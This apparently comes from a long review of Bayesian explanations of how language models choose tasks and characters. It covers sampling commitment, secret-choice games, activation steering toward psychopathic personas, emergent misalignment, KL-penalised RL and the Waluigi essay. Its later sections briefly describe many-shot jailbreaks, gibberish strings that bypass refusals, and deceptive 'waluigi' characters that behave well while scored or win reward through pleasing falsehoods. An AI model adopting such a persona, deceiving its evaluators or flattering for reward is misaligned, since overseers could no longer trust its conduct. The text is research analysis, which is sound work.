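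The composite explanation has its own difficulty here, because no training prompt mixed tasks. A perfect predictor for that training data would give the composite concept a prior of zero. The even split must therefore come from how the network generalises to unfamiliar prompts. Xiong and colleagues also prove that a seven-layer transformer could produce such splits by checking which task each example matches, averaging the matches and weighting the tasks' answers accordingly. This procedure in effect counts examples, without computing a posterior over single tasks.

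A second test would ask for several answers in a row, like the earlier test with five emails. If the model's posterior is split between two single tasks, the second answer would follow the first answer's task 98% of the time under the assumptions above. Under the composite concept, it would do so only half the time. Xiong and colleagues scored one answer per prompt, so they did not run this test. Kim and colleagues asked models for long series of answers, but did not mix tasks.

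Xiong and colleagues noticed that once a model has produced the first token of an answer, it tends to continue with a single task. They call this "generation collapse". It doesn't distinguish between the explanations, because even a composite concept assigns each answer to one task.

### How sampling narrows a broad posterior

Generation collapse is an example of the effect in Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, where the words already written narrowed down who the author could be. As a model generates text, this narrowing can take it from a broad posterior to near certainty within a few sentences.

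Suppose a prompt leaves two concepts, A and B, equally likely, and each new sentence is one of two types. The first type has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, and the second has the reverse. A sentence of either type is nine times as likely under one concept as under the other, so the first sentence moves the posterior probability of A from 0.5 to either 0.9 or 0.1. A second sentence of the same type makes the odds 81 to 1, which moves the probability to 0.988 or 0.012.

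The second sentence may favour a different concept from the first. When the weight of A is 0.9, the second sentence favours A with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and the weight then rises to 0.988. In the other 18% of cases, it returns to 0.5. The average weight after the second sentence is therefore 0.82 × 0.988 + 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as before, as the martingale property requires.

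| Sentences written | Average weight of A over all runs | Runs in which one concept has more than 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 95% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 99.9% |

After ten sentences, nearly every run has settled on one of the two concepts, half on each. A reader would have to sample many replies to the same prompt to tell whether the prompt or the sampling determined the concept. Settling on a concept adds no information about what the user wanted, so if the user had A in mind, half of the runs end up almost certain of the wrong concept.

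Always taking the most probable token hides the uncertainty further. If A had a weight of 0.51 after the prompt, every run would produce the same output, even though B was almost as likely.

### The game of twenty questions

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the game of twenty questions to argue that dialogue systems don't commit to one option at the start. In the game, one player thinks of an object, and the other tries to identify it with up to twenty yes-or-no questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start. According to the paper, a language model doesn't pick one, and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones. At any point, many objects may fit all the answers so far.

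The evidence comes from the end of the game, when the player gives up and asks for the object. The model names one that fits its earlier answers, but if the player regenerates that reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. This couldn't happen if the model had fixed an object at the start and reported it each time.

Shanahan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to characters. They describe a dialogue agent as a "superposition of simulacra", meaning a distribution over all the characters consistent with the conversation, which narrows as the conversation continues. At any time, they say, only a tiny subset of these characters has a probability significantly above zero. They therefore allow for considerable concentration, but reject the idea that the model picks one character in advance.

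The game is also compatible with a sharp posterior over tasks. A model may put all its probability on the text being a game of twenty questions, yet spread its probability over many objects that the answerer could have in mind. An ideal Bayesian predicting transcripts of real games would be equally uncertain about the object, because the answers so far don't identify it.

### Whether models fix a hidden choice

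Later experiments tested directly whether models make hidden choices. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, showed Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Up to this point, the text was the same in every run, so each model's internal state was also the same, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When Shkolnikov then asked each model which option it had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

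A single choice written in the text was enough to turn the models' broad distribution into a sharp one. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave it about 99.9% of the probability. When Shkolnikov sampled an option and kept it in the text, the models later preferred that option in about 99% of cases.

*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) reports guessing games in which models gave different answers about their secret at different points, with drift rates between 17% and 100%. The paper treats the drift as a sign of unstable beliefs. Shkolnikov found similar drift when the model had no stored choice, and almost none when the choice was in the text. The different answers could therefore be separate draws from a broad distribution rather than changes in a belief.

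Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, explain why a model has no record of a choice it didn't write down. A transformer stores intermediate results for the tokens it has read, but these depend only on the tokens and the fixed weights. The only random step is when a program picks a token. Hidden reasoning can hold a secret if the model writes the secret there and the system keeps that reasoning between turns, as some newer systems do. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) likewise proposes a private working memory as the remedy.

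A host without a secret can still play perfectly. In Bulls-and-Cows, the guesser tries to find a five-digit number, and the host reports how many digits are right and how many are in the right place. There are 27,216 possible numbers. Suppose that before each answer, the host picks at random one of the numbers that still fit, and answers as if it were the secret. If C₀ numbers are possible at the start and Cₜ remain after t answers, the probability of those answers is

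(C₁/C₀) × (C₂/C₁) × … × (Cₜ/Cₜ₋₁) = Cₜ/C₀.

An honest host, who picks a secret number at random before the game, gives the same answers with the same probability as a host without a secret, because Cₜ of the C₀ numbers lead to those answers. In Kocakir and Ugurdag's simulations, games with either host took 5.92 guesses on average. With the honest host, the median count of remaining numbers fell from 27,216 to 3,864 after one answer, then to 542, 53.5, 5 and, by the fifth answer, 1. The host without a secret also commits to a number gradually, through its own answers.

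Real assistants do worse than this ideal. In all five games that Kocakir and Ugurdag played against ChatGPT Voice in November 2026, the assistant contradicted its earlier answers, with the first contradiction coming between turns 4 and 7. At the end, it either named a number that conflicted with most of its answers or said it had forgotten the number. The contradictions show that the assistant failed to work out which answers remained possible. The lack of a stored secret doesn't explain them, since the ideal host has none either.

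*On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a similar failure in 17 models. Suppose a model has secretly chosen a number from 1 to 10, and ten copies of the conversation each ask about a different number. The ten probabilities of "yes" should add up to 1, whether the model has a fixed choice or only a coherent distribution over choices. The paper reports that they don't, and suggests that the models were estimating how often a human guess is correct. When the models did say yes, they favoured the number seven. The models therefore lacked a fixed choice, and their answers didn't match a coherent posterior over choices either.

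### Single tokens that decide an answer

In the example with A and B, every sentence provides the same amount of evidence. In real text, most of the narrowing can happen at one word. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, looked for such points in GPT-3.5's answers to questions from seven tasks. They started with one answer generated by taking the most probable token at every step. At each position, they substituted every alternative token with a probability of at least 5%, sampled 30 continuations for each and recorded the final answers. They then looked for sudden changes in the distribution of final answers from one position to the next.

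One question required the model to identify an actress born on June 19, 1972. For the first 33 tokens, the most likely final answer was Robin Tunney, which was correct. When the model then wrote "Mia", the distribution collapsed onto Mia Sara. Replacing "Mia" with "Robin" led to very different outcomes. By the end of the text, the model was close to 100% confident in the wrong answer, so measuring its confidence only there would have missed the earlier uncertainty.

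| Task | Answers with at least one sudden change |
|---|---|
| Tracking a coin through flips | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of names | 63% |
| Multiple-choice mathematics (AQuA) | 30% |
| Arithmetic word problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that chain several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Writing a story with one of two endings | 7% |

Some of the changes came at unexpected places, such as an opening bracket. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that models are in effect deciding on the outcome as they sample each token. They also connect the sudden changes to the Bayesian account, in which a new piece of evidence can change which concept is most probable.

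However, most answers outside the last-letter task showed no sudden change, and in most of those cases the model gave one outcome a high probability throughout. The experiment also tracks final answers, so it provides little evidence about uncertainty over tasks. For example, GPT-3.5 can assign a high probability to the task of identifying an actress while splitting its probability among several names. The study covered only one model and 30 questions per task, partly because a single analysis used about a million tokens.

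With few samples, random variation can look like a sudden change. *Forking Fast* (2026) addresses this with a statistical model that separates real changes from sampling noise. The paper describes the same pattern of long stable stretches divided by sharp changes, some after a single token.

### Wrong answers when the right one was available

If an answer can depend on one token, a model may answer wrongly even when the right answer was fairly probable. Yeom and colleagues measured how often this happens in nine instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models with 0.8 to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 3,000 short factual questions and always took the most probable token. They estimate a concept's probability by adding up the probabilities of all the tokens that can begin it, and they call a wrong answer a "commitment failure" if the right concept had a probability of at least 0.2 at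 the first token.

Such failures made up 16% of wrong answers for the smallest models, 41% for Qwen2.5 72B and 47% for Llama 3.1 70B. These shares probably overstate how often the model gave the right answer substantial probability. In about 80% of the failures, the model began with a valid opening but continued to a wrong answer, so the opening's probability may have come from a wrong answer that begins the same way, as in the Adam Smith example. The clearer cases, in which the first token was wrong, made up 3 to 10% of all wrong answers.

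For Qwen3.5 9B, Yeom and colleagues compared these clearer failures with correct answers that had also passed the 0.2 threshold. The most probable spelling of the right answer had an average probability of 0.26 in the failures and 0.78 in the correct answers. They first attribute this gap to probability being split among spellings, as with Saint Basil's Cathedral, but their appendix gives a different explanation for larger instruction-tuned models. In this model's failures, a single spelling typically held about 98% of the right concept's probability. The main difference was in the concept's total probability, which was about 0.26 in the failures and 0.79 in the correct answers.

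The failures are therefore mostly cases in which several answers have substantial probability and a wrong one has the highest. In instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average probability of the wrong first token rose from 0.31 at the smallest size to 0.57 at the largest, while in the corresponding base models it stayed near 0.30. Even at 0.57, the posterior over answers is far from concentrated on one concept, but the reply looks as definite as any other.

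Yeom and colleagues also prove a proposition about what happens after the first token. Let p be a concept's probability beforehand, γ the chance that the concept produces one of its own openings, and ε the largest chance that any other concept produces one of them. Given only that the next token is one of these openings, Bayes' rule makes the concept's new probability at least

γp / [γp + (1 − p)ε].

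If p is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, the concept's posterior probability is 0.989. The posterior concentrates on the concept whether or not it is the right one, which explains why the next few words are often nearly certain.

Their own version is for the particular token that appears, and it doesn't hold in general. Suppose two concepts are equally likely and each opens with "C" with probability 0.001, while the first also opens with "Saint" with probability 0.9. Seeing "C" leaves the odds even, but their bound puts the first concept's probability at 0.998. The proof uses the probability of any valid opening in place of the probability of the one that appeared. The proposition is correct when other concepts never use these openings.

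### Shortcuts and leading questions

*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) also describes competition between concepts. In its model, the posterior is over pairs of a key (a cue in the prompt) and a task associated with it. One example is the question of whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Hu and colleagues argue that a common association can outweigh the rarer one that the question requires.

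Their main theorem is that the shortcut answer becomes more probable than the correct one if its key and task are sufficiently more common in training text. It assumes that the prompt doesn't change the relative weights of the two candidates, so the posterior odds between them equal the prior odds. The theorem doesn't show that this assumption holds.

To test the idea, Hu and colleagues wrote 2,925 main questions. Each described a scientist and named two candidates, and a decisive fact ruled out one of them. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight combinations of model and reasoning setting. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered separate questions about both candidates for 76% of the main questions, but it still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, error rates fell to 3.4% or less, and to zero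 in six of the eight combinations.

A simple preference for common names doesn't explain these errors. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, which was the case in 61% of questions. Hu and colleagues suggest that specific associations, such as those between a person and an award, matter more than fame. They acknowledge that they can't observe the posterior or measure the relevant frequencies in training data. Their results also include only one answer per question, so an error could come from a sharp posterior on the wrong candidate or from a nearly even posterior from which the model happened to sample the wrong candidate.

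*Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* applies the mixture view to leading questions. For example, asking for evidence that a food additive is harmful can shift weight towards concepts consistent with that claim. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Mistral 7B scored 64% with the original wording and 52% with one kind of biased wording. Llama 3.1 8B scored 49% with the original wording, but answered only 4% of the questions correctly in every one of the three wordings.

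The paper's method counters this with activation steering, which adds a vector to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. The vector comes from the difference between pairs of prompts with opposite slants. The method adds this vector at seven strengths, from −3 to 3, and averages the resulting predictions, giving more weight to strengths that suit the prompt. The share of TruthfulQA questions that Mistral got right under all three wordings rose from 30% to 59%, but the same measure fell from 59% to 50% for Llama on MMLU.

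The best strength varied from prompt to prompt, which the paper attributes to different mixtures of concepts. Choosing the best strength for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy from a baseline of about 35% to about 70%, though part of that gain would come from having seven attempts at each question. Each wording could produce a sharp posterior on a different concept, so the sensitivity to wording doesn't show that the posterior is broad.

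## Shifting belief between characters through examples, steering and post-training

Activation steering can counter a leading question. If a model's behaviour depends on a posterior over characters, adding a vector to its activations might also favour one character, much as evidence in the prompt does. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) combines the effects of steering and prompt evidence in one formula and tests how well it predicts a model's answers.

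### One formula for examples and steering

The formula concerns a target character, such as a psychopath, and groups every other way of behaving into a single rival. It gives the log-odds, which is the logarithm of the target's posterior divided by the rival's:

log-odds = b + γ · N^(1−α) + a · m.

Here b is the log-odds before any examples, which represents the prior. N is the number of examples in the prompt, all showing answers that the target would give, and m is the steering strength. The constants γ and a set how much examples and steering count. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−log-odds)), turns the log-odds into a probability, which gives an S-shaped curve.

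The middle term starts by assuming that each answer that disagrees with a character lowers that character's log-likelihood by a fixed amount. All the examples agree with the target, so the evidence should grow in proportion to the number of examples, N. Real models learn more slowly than this as a prompt grows, so Bigelow and colleagues multiply the evidence by a discount, N^(−α). The discount acts like the power in a fractional posterior, and it falls as the prompt gets longer. As long as α is below 1, the total evidence has no upper limit and the posterior keeps sharpening, but each example adds less than the one before.

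The steering term relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode concepts as directions in their activation space. If the log-odds are a linear function of the activations, adding m copies of the steering vector, which again comes from contrasting inputs, shifts the log-odds by the same amount whatever the prompt contains. Bigelow and colleagues therefore describe steering as a change in the prior. The algebra would be the same if steering added a fixed amount of evidence, so the results can't distinguish these two descriptions. They are evidence against the idea that steering changes how much each example shifts the log-odds, which would require a term that multiplies m by N, the number of examples.

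The main experiments used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and five sets of 1,000 questions. Each question asked whether the model would say a given statement. The sets represented psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The character's answer was "yes" to half the questions and "no" to the rest, so a general tendency to say yes would not count as adopting the character. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of examples from 0 to 128 and used 29 steering strengths. For each combination, they averaged the probability of the character's answer over 100 random prompts, then fitted the formula's four constants to these averages.

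To test the formula, they left out some of the steering strengths and predicted the results for them.

| Prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Five characters, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.98 |
| Five characters, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.98 |
| Five characters, Gemma 2 9B | 0.97 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.98 |
| Sentiment task with its labels swapped around | 0.96 |
| Traits with a high prior, such as an interest in science | 0.87 |

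The formula also predicts how many examples it takes for the target to overtake its rival. For the three smaller models, the predicted and observed numbers of examples correlated at 0.97, 0.91 and 0.97. Llama 3.1 70B adopted the characters after only a few examples.

Steering followed the formula only within a limited range. At high strengths, answers drifted towards chance even when the prompt contained many examples. In some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. Bigelow and colleagues suggest that such models may represent beliefs non-linearly, or that the method they used failed to find a suitable vector.

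### A character with a prior of one in a thousand

For simplicity, suppose there is no discount, a character has a prior of 0.001, and each example provides 0.5 nats of evidence. The log-odds start at −6.9 and rise by 0.5 per example, so they reach zero, a probability of 50%, after about 14 examples. Raising the character's probability from 5% to 95% takes 5.9 nats, or about 12 examples. Steering worth 3 nats raises the log-odds as much as six examples.

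| Examples | Posterior without steering | Posterior with steering worth 3 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.52 |
| 12 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| 14 | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| 20 | 0.96 | 0.998 |

The first four examples raise the probability by less than one percentage point, while the ninth to twelfth raise it by 24. Each example adds the same amount to the log-odds, but the curve looks sudden because a given step in log-odds changes a probability near 0.5 much more than one near 0 or 1. A developer who tested this model with only four examples would see almost no sign of the character.

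With the discount, each example provides less evidence than the one before. If α is 0.5 and γ is 1.86, the crossing stays at about 14 examples, but the first example provides 1.86 nats and the fourteenth only 0.25. The rise from 5% to 95% now takes about 24 examples, and the same steering makes the crossing happen 9 examples earlier instead of 6.

### Why a steep curve is weak evidence

The Bayesian account predicts an S-shaped curve, but other mechanisms would produce the same shape. A language model computes a score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them. When only "yes" and "no" are possible, the probability of "yes" is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Anything that moves this difference steadily therefore produces an S-shaped curve. A network could do this by gradually favouring answers that resemble those in the prompt,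 without representing a character. Arora and colleagues also found that a plain logistic function fitted complete learning curves slightly better than their Bayesian formula did.

The fit also assumes that the probability of the character's answer equals the posterior on the character. If a model gives that answer 70% of the time, the formula assigns the character a weight of 0.7. But a model that put all its weight on a character who gives that answer only 70% of the time would produce the same data.

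Bigelow and colleagues report that the formula fits averages over many prompts better than it fits the raw data. The average would rise smoothly even if the model switched abruptly on every prompt, provided the switch came after a different number of examples each time. An average of 0.5 could then come from prompts that are all close to 0 or 1.

Bigelow and colleagues measured only one kind of behaviour for each character. A stronger test would measure several. If 14 yes-or-no answers are enough to make a model treat the character it is writing as a psychopath, its advice and stories should also change after about 14 examples. If the behaviours changed after very different numbers of examples, that would suggest the model had learned separate habits.

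### Beliefs that change as a model reads

Examples that all favour one character move a model's belief in one direction, but ordinary text can move it back and forth. *Stories in Space*, which describes the happiness ratings that fell and recovered with the hero's fortunes, also examines how a model represents such changes. Bigelow and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to rate six emotions from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a story. They averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, and rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1.

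They then trained linear probes to predict these ratings from activations recorded while the model read the story alone, with no question about emotions. On stories not used in training, the typical error was 0.09. The activations therefore contained the information before any question was asked, which makes it less likely that the question created the belief.

Steering the model towards one emotion often changed others. For example, steering it towards sadness also raised its ratings of anger and lowered those of happiness. The size of these side effects correlated with how close the emotions were in a map built from the model's ratings (r = 0.65). A vector meant for one character could therefore also make related characters more likely, which complicates the idea that steering changes the prior of a single concept.

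A story can be both sad and surprising, so the six ratings need not add up to 1 and are not a posterior over rival concepts. Each rating is also an average, which does not measure spread. A rating of 5 could come from confidence that a story is moderately sad, or from an even split between very sad and not sad at all.

### Post-training as evidence about an Assistant

The persona selection model extends this reasoning from prompts to training. In pre-training, a network learns many characters, including many hypotheses about what an AI assistant is like. Each post-training example acts as evidence about these hypotheses, shifting weight towards those under which the Assistant would give the reply in the example.

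Post-training still leaves a distribution over Assistants, not a single consistent character, and a conversation can shift that distribution further. Marks, Lindsey and Olah use this to explain many-shot jailbreaks, in which a prompt lists many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In their account, the examples give the model overwhelming evidence that this particular Assistant complies with everything.

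Some of the evidence concerns how training generalises. A model trained to use archaic names for birds began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, for instance by saying that the United States has 38 states. Another model was trained on written statements that an assistant called Pangolin replies in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, it used German, although its training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Both results make sense if training changes what a model predicts about a character.

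Assistants also sometimes describe themselves as if they were human, which developers had no reason to train them to do. In an answer about sugar cravings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". A Claude model that ran a vending business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Marks, Lindsey and Olah attribute such statements to the human characters in the training text.

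Internal activations provide more direct evidence. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) extracted directions in activation space for many kinds of character, and found an axis that tracks how far a model is operating as its default Assistant. They also found that steering away from the Assistant makes models more likely to identify as something else, and that movement along the axis predicts "persona drift", in which a model slips into harmful or bizarre behaviour. According to the persona selection model, the same axis exists before post-training, where it seems to represent helpful human characters.

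A position on this axis doesn't show how concentrated the posterior is. At a point halfway along, the posterior could be concentrated on a character who is only partly like an assistant, or split between the Assistant and a very different character.

Some model behaviour seems unlike that of any character. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed in its reasoning, said no in its answer, and then corrected itself. Certain strings of near-gibberish can also make models comply with requests they would normally refuse. Marks, Lindsey and Olah reply that in such cases the network is still portraying the Assistant, but doing it badly. This may be right, but it makes the account harder to refute, because strange behaviour can be explained as a poor portrayal while human-like behaviour still counts as support.

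They also acknowledge that the evidence from activations may be biased. Representations that a network reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find reuse more often than it occurs. They leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything that an AI assistant does. The possibilities range from a neutral simulator, where all goals belong to the characters, to a network that has its own goals and plays the Assistant only when that serves those goals. Long reinforcement learning could also distort the Assistant until it no longer resembles any character in the training text, and the account makes no firm prediction about when.

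### Emergent misalignment as a test

The best-known evidence for this account comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, 2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without mentioning them. The resulting model also gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code. About 20% of its answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, compared with almost none of the original model's. According to the summary of the experiment in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect did not appear when the training code was secure or when the context presented the insecure code as educational.

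The educational control fits the persona selection model well. Somebody who writes unsafe code for a lesson on security is being helpful, while somebody who slips it into a customer's program may be malicious. The code is much the same, so it can't explain the difference in results by itself. Developers use this effect deliberately in a related technique called inoculation prompting. They add an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts, and the model no longer becomes broadly misaligned.

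One objection is that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. Most insecure code comes from careless programmers, so a model that learned to write it and stayed friendly would also have matched human behaviour. Defenders can answer that the training examples looked worse than carelessness, because the requested code had flaws inserted for no apparent reason, and that the account requires only a rise in malicious behaviour above the original level. A prediction made before the experiment would have answered the objection better than either argument.

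The 20% figure is harder to interpret. The fine-tuned model's posterior could be mixed, with a weight of 0.2 on a malicious character and 0.8 on an ordinary assistant, or it could be concentrated on one character who behaves badly a fifth of the time. Answers to questions in separate conversations can't distinguish these explanations, but a series of answers in one conversation could. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five questions in a row, in the simplest case, where the malicious character always behaves badly and the ordinary assistant never does.

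| Explanation | All five answers misaligned | None misaligned | Some of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed posterior over two consistent characters | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| One inconsistent character | 0.03% | 33% | 67% |

Real results would probably lie in between. The share of misaligned answers in Betley and colleagues' results varied widely from question to question, which counts against the simplest mixture, one of two completely consistent characters. Under that mixture, the share would be close to 20% for every question unless the question itself favoured one of the characters.

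The amount of training data also makes the mixed posterior hard to explain. If each example favoured a malicious author over a well-meaning one by only 0.01 nats, 6,000 examples would together provide 60 nats, enough to overcome a prior of one in 10²⁵. An ideal Bayesian learner would then be almost certain that the Assistant was malicious.

Belief may stay split between characters after fine-tuning because the examples fit some of them equally well. The persona selection model lists malice, sabotage and general sarcasm as traits that would each explain the training code, and carelessness could be another. If a careless character writes this code exactly as often as a malicious one, the examples rule out good programmers but never change the odds between these two. If the careless character was four times as probable at the start, the malicious one ends with a weight of 20%, however many examples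 there are. But fine-tuning may also be a poor approximation to Bayesian updating, and the share of misaligned answers doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian updating

Fine-tuning on fixed examples resembles updating on ordinary evidence, because there is a text to explain. Reinforcement learning instead scores replies the model has written itself. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) showed that one common form of reinforcement learning still has a Bayesian interpretation.

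In this form, developers reward good replies but penalise the model for moving far from its original distribution. Write π₀(y) for the original probability of a reply y, r(y) for its reward, and π for the new distribution. Training aims to maximise

average reward − β · KL(π, π₀),

where the KL divergence measures the move and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible distribution is

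π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, substitute this expression into the objective, which becomes β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*). Only the second part depends on π, and it is smallest when π equals π*.

The result has the form of Bayes' rule. The original model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the trained model is the posterior. A smaller β concentrates the posterior more on high-reward replies. If two replies are equally likely at first and have rewards of 1 and 0, the odds in favour of the better-rewarded one after training are 2.7 to 1 when β is 1, 7.4 to 1 when β is 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 when β is 0.1. With no penalty, the best distribution puts all its probability on the replies with the highest reward.

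This posterior is over replies, whereas the concentration claim concerns concepts. If the original model is a mixture of characters, the formula also gives each character a new weight:

new weight of c ∝ p(c) · average of exp(r/β) over the replies that c would write.

Characters whose replies receive high rewards gain weight. Each character's own distribution also shifts towards its best-rewarded replies, which can narrow the output even if the characters' weights stay the same.

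Suppose that two characters are equally likely, and that each gives the same ideal reply 10% of the time. Their other replies differ. The ideal reply earns a reward of 1, and every other reply earns 0. With β at 0.1, training raises the probability of the ideal reply from 10% to 99.96%. Each character still has a probability of one half, because both earned the same rewards. On a prompt that training didn't cover, the two could still behave completely differently.

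The formula describes a perfectly optimised model, but real training does not fully optimise the model. It also assumes that the reward measures what developers want. If flattery earns a higher reward, the posterior will concentrate on flattery.

### Narrow outputs after post-training

Post-trained models produce measurably less varied text. In *How Alignment Shrinks the Generative Horizon*, Yang and Holtzman (2025) measure this with the branching factor, which is roughly the number of plausible next tokens at each step. It is the exponential of the average entropy per token, so a model that always chose among four equally likely tokens would have a branching factor of 4. In one comparison, post-training reduced the branching factor from about 12 to about 1.2, which is a drop in entropy from about 3.6 bits per token to about 0.26.

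They also found that the branching factor tends to fall as a reply gets longer, and that base models, which have had no post-training, narrow similarly if their reply starts with a typical assistant opening such as "Sure". They suggest that post-training mainly steers a model towards openings that the base model would already have continued predictably. If so, some of the narrowing would be commitment through sampling, which starts with the first few words.

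A low branching factor means that the distribution over tokens is sharp, but the posterior over concepts can still be broad. In the extreme case of the two characters who share an ideal reply, the branching factor is close to 1 while the posterior is still evenly split. Sampling settings can narrow the output further without changing the model. Many programs use a temperature below 1, which exaggerates differences between probabilities. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, probabilities of 60% and 40% for two tokens become 69% and 31%.

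The steering experiments also suggest that models can still adopt other characters after post-training. Bigelow and colleagues tested only post-trained models. Post-training discourages psychopathic answers, but these models adopted a psychopathic character within 128 examples. In Bayesian terms, post-training had lowered that character's prior probability without reducing it to zero.

### The Waluigi argument

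*The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 essay, argues that some bad characters are especially hard to remove. The name comes from Waluigi, a mischievous counterpart of Nintendo's Luigi. In the essay, a "luigi" is a character with the traits developers want, and a "waluigi" is one who only pretends to have them. A prompt that describes a polite and honest assistant fits both, so the model initially gives some probability to each.

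The essay then argues that a single act that only a waluigi would commit, such as announcing a rebellion, rules out the luigi. Good behaviour can't rule out the waluigi, because a waluigi pretending to be a luigi would behave just as well. It concludes that waluigis are "attractor states" and that a long enough conversation will end in one.

The distinguishability condition in Xie and colleagues' theory fails when one character imitates the other perfectly. Both characters then give the same probability to every well-behaved reply, so the KL divergence between them is zero and their odds never move from the prior odds. This part of the argument is sound, and it implies that no amount of good behaviour can concentrate the posterior on either character.

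The claim about attractors doesn't follow, because a waluigi does harm only if it sometimes stops imitating the luigi, and stopping reveals it. In an example from a commenter on the essay, a luigi always writes "A", a waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and the two are equally likely at first. Every "A" then doubles the odds in favour of the luigi. As the text gets longer, the chance that a "B" has appeared approaches 50%, which is the waluigi's prior. The martingale property leads to the same answer, since a model's average belief can't drift towards the waluigi while it samples from its own predictions.

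Other commenters defended the conclusion by pointing to limited memory. If the model sees only the last ten replies, the waluigi's weight can't fall below 1 in 1,025, which it reaches after ten "A"s in a row. Each new reply then has about a 1 in 2,050 chance of being a "B". If a waluigi that has revealed itself always writes "B" from then on, the model will eventually write a "B" and never go back to "A". The discounting of old coin tosses that Gupta and colleagues measured would have a similar effect. Even so, the essay's writer accepted that the change isn't inevitable, because a model can get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

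The change is permanent only if we also assume that a good character never slips. Suppose instead that a luigi gives a rude reply once in a thousand times and a waluigi once in ten. A rude reply then favours the waluigi by 100 to 1. Each polite reply afterwards favours the luigi by 1.11 to 1, so belief returns to its earlier level after about 44 of them.

As evidence, the essay cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot of early 2023. The chatbot sometimes became hostile during a conversation, and in the examples collected at the time, it never became polite again. Those examples came from users who shared striking failures, so they are weak evidence of how often the chatbot recovered.

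The essay also claims that training a model to have a trait makes the opposite trait easier to produce, because describing a complex character takes a lot of information while reversing it takes very little. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* objects that most traits have no exact opposite. The opposite of a Christian preacher, for example, could be a Satanist, an atheist or a scientist. It also argues that the effect shouldn't appear for simple traits. A model has already learned what "kind" and "unkind" mean from ordinary text, so asking for kindness doesn't make unkindness any easier to produce.

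According to the essay, reinforcement learning doesn't remove the problem, because a deceptive character behaves well while people are scoring it. The formula for KL-penalised training partly supports this. If two characters earn the same rewards, training leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged, so it can't eliminate a perfect imitator, but it can't favour one either. Commenters raised this second point against the essay's further suggestion that such training makes deception worse. For that to happen, deceptive characters would have to earn higher rewards than honest ones, which they could if the people or programs assigning the scores preferred pleasing falsehoods to unwelcome truths.
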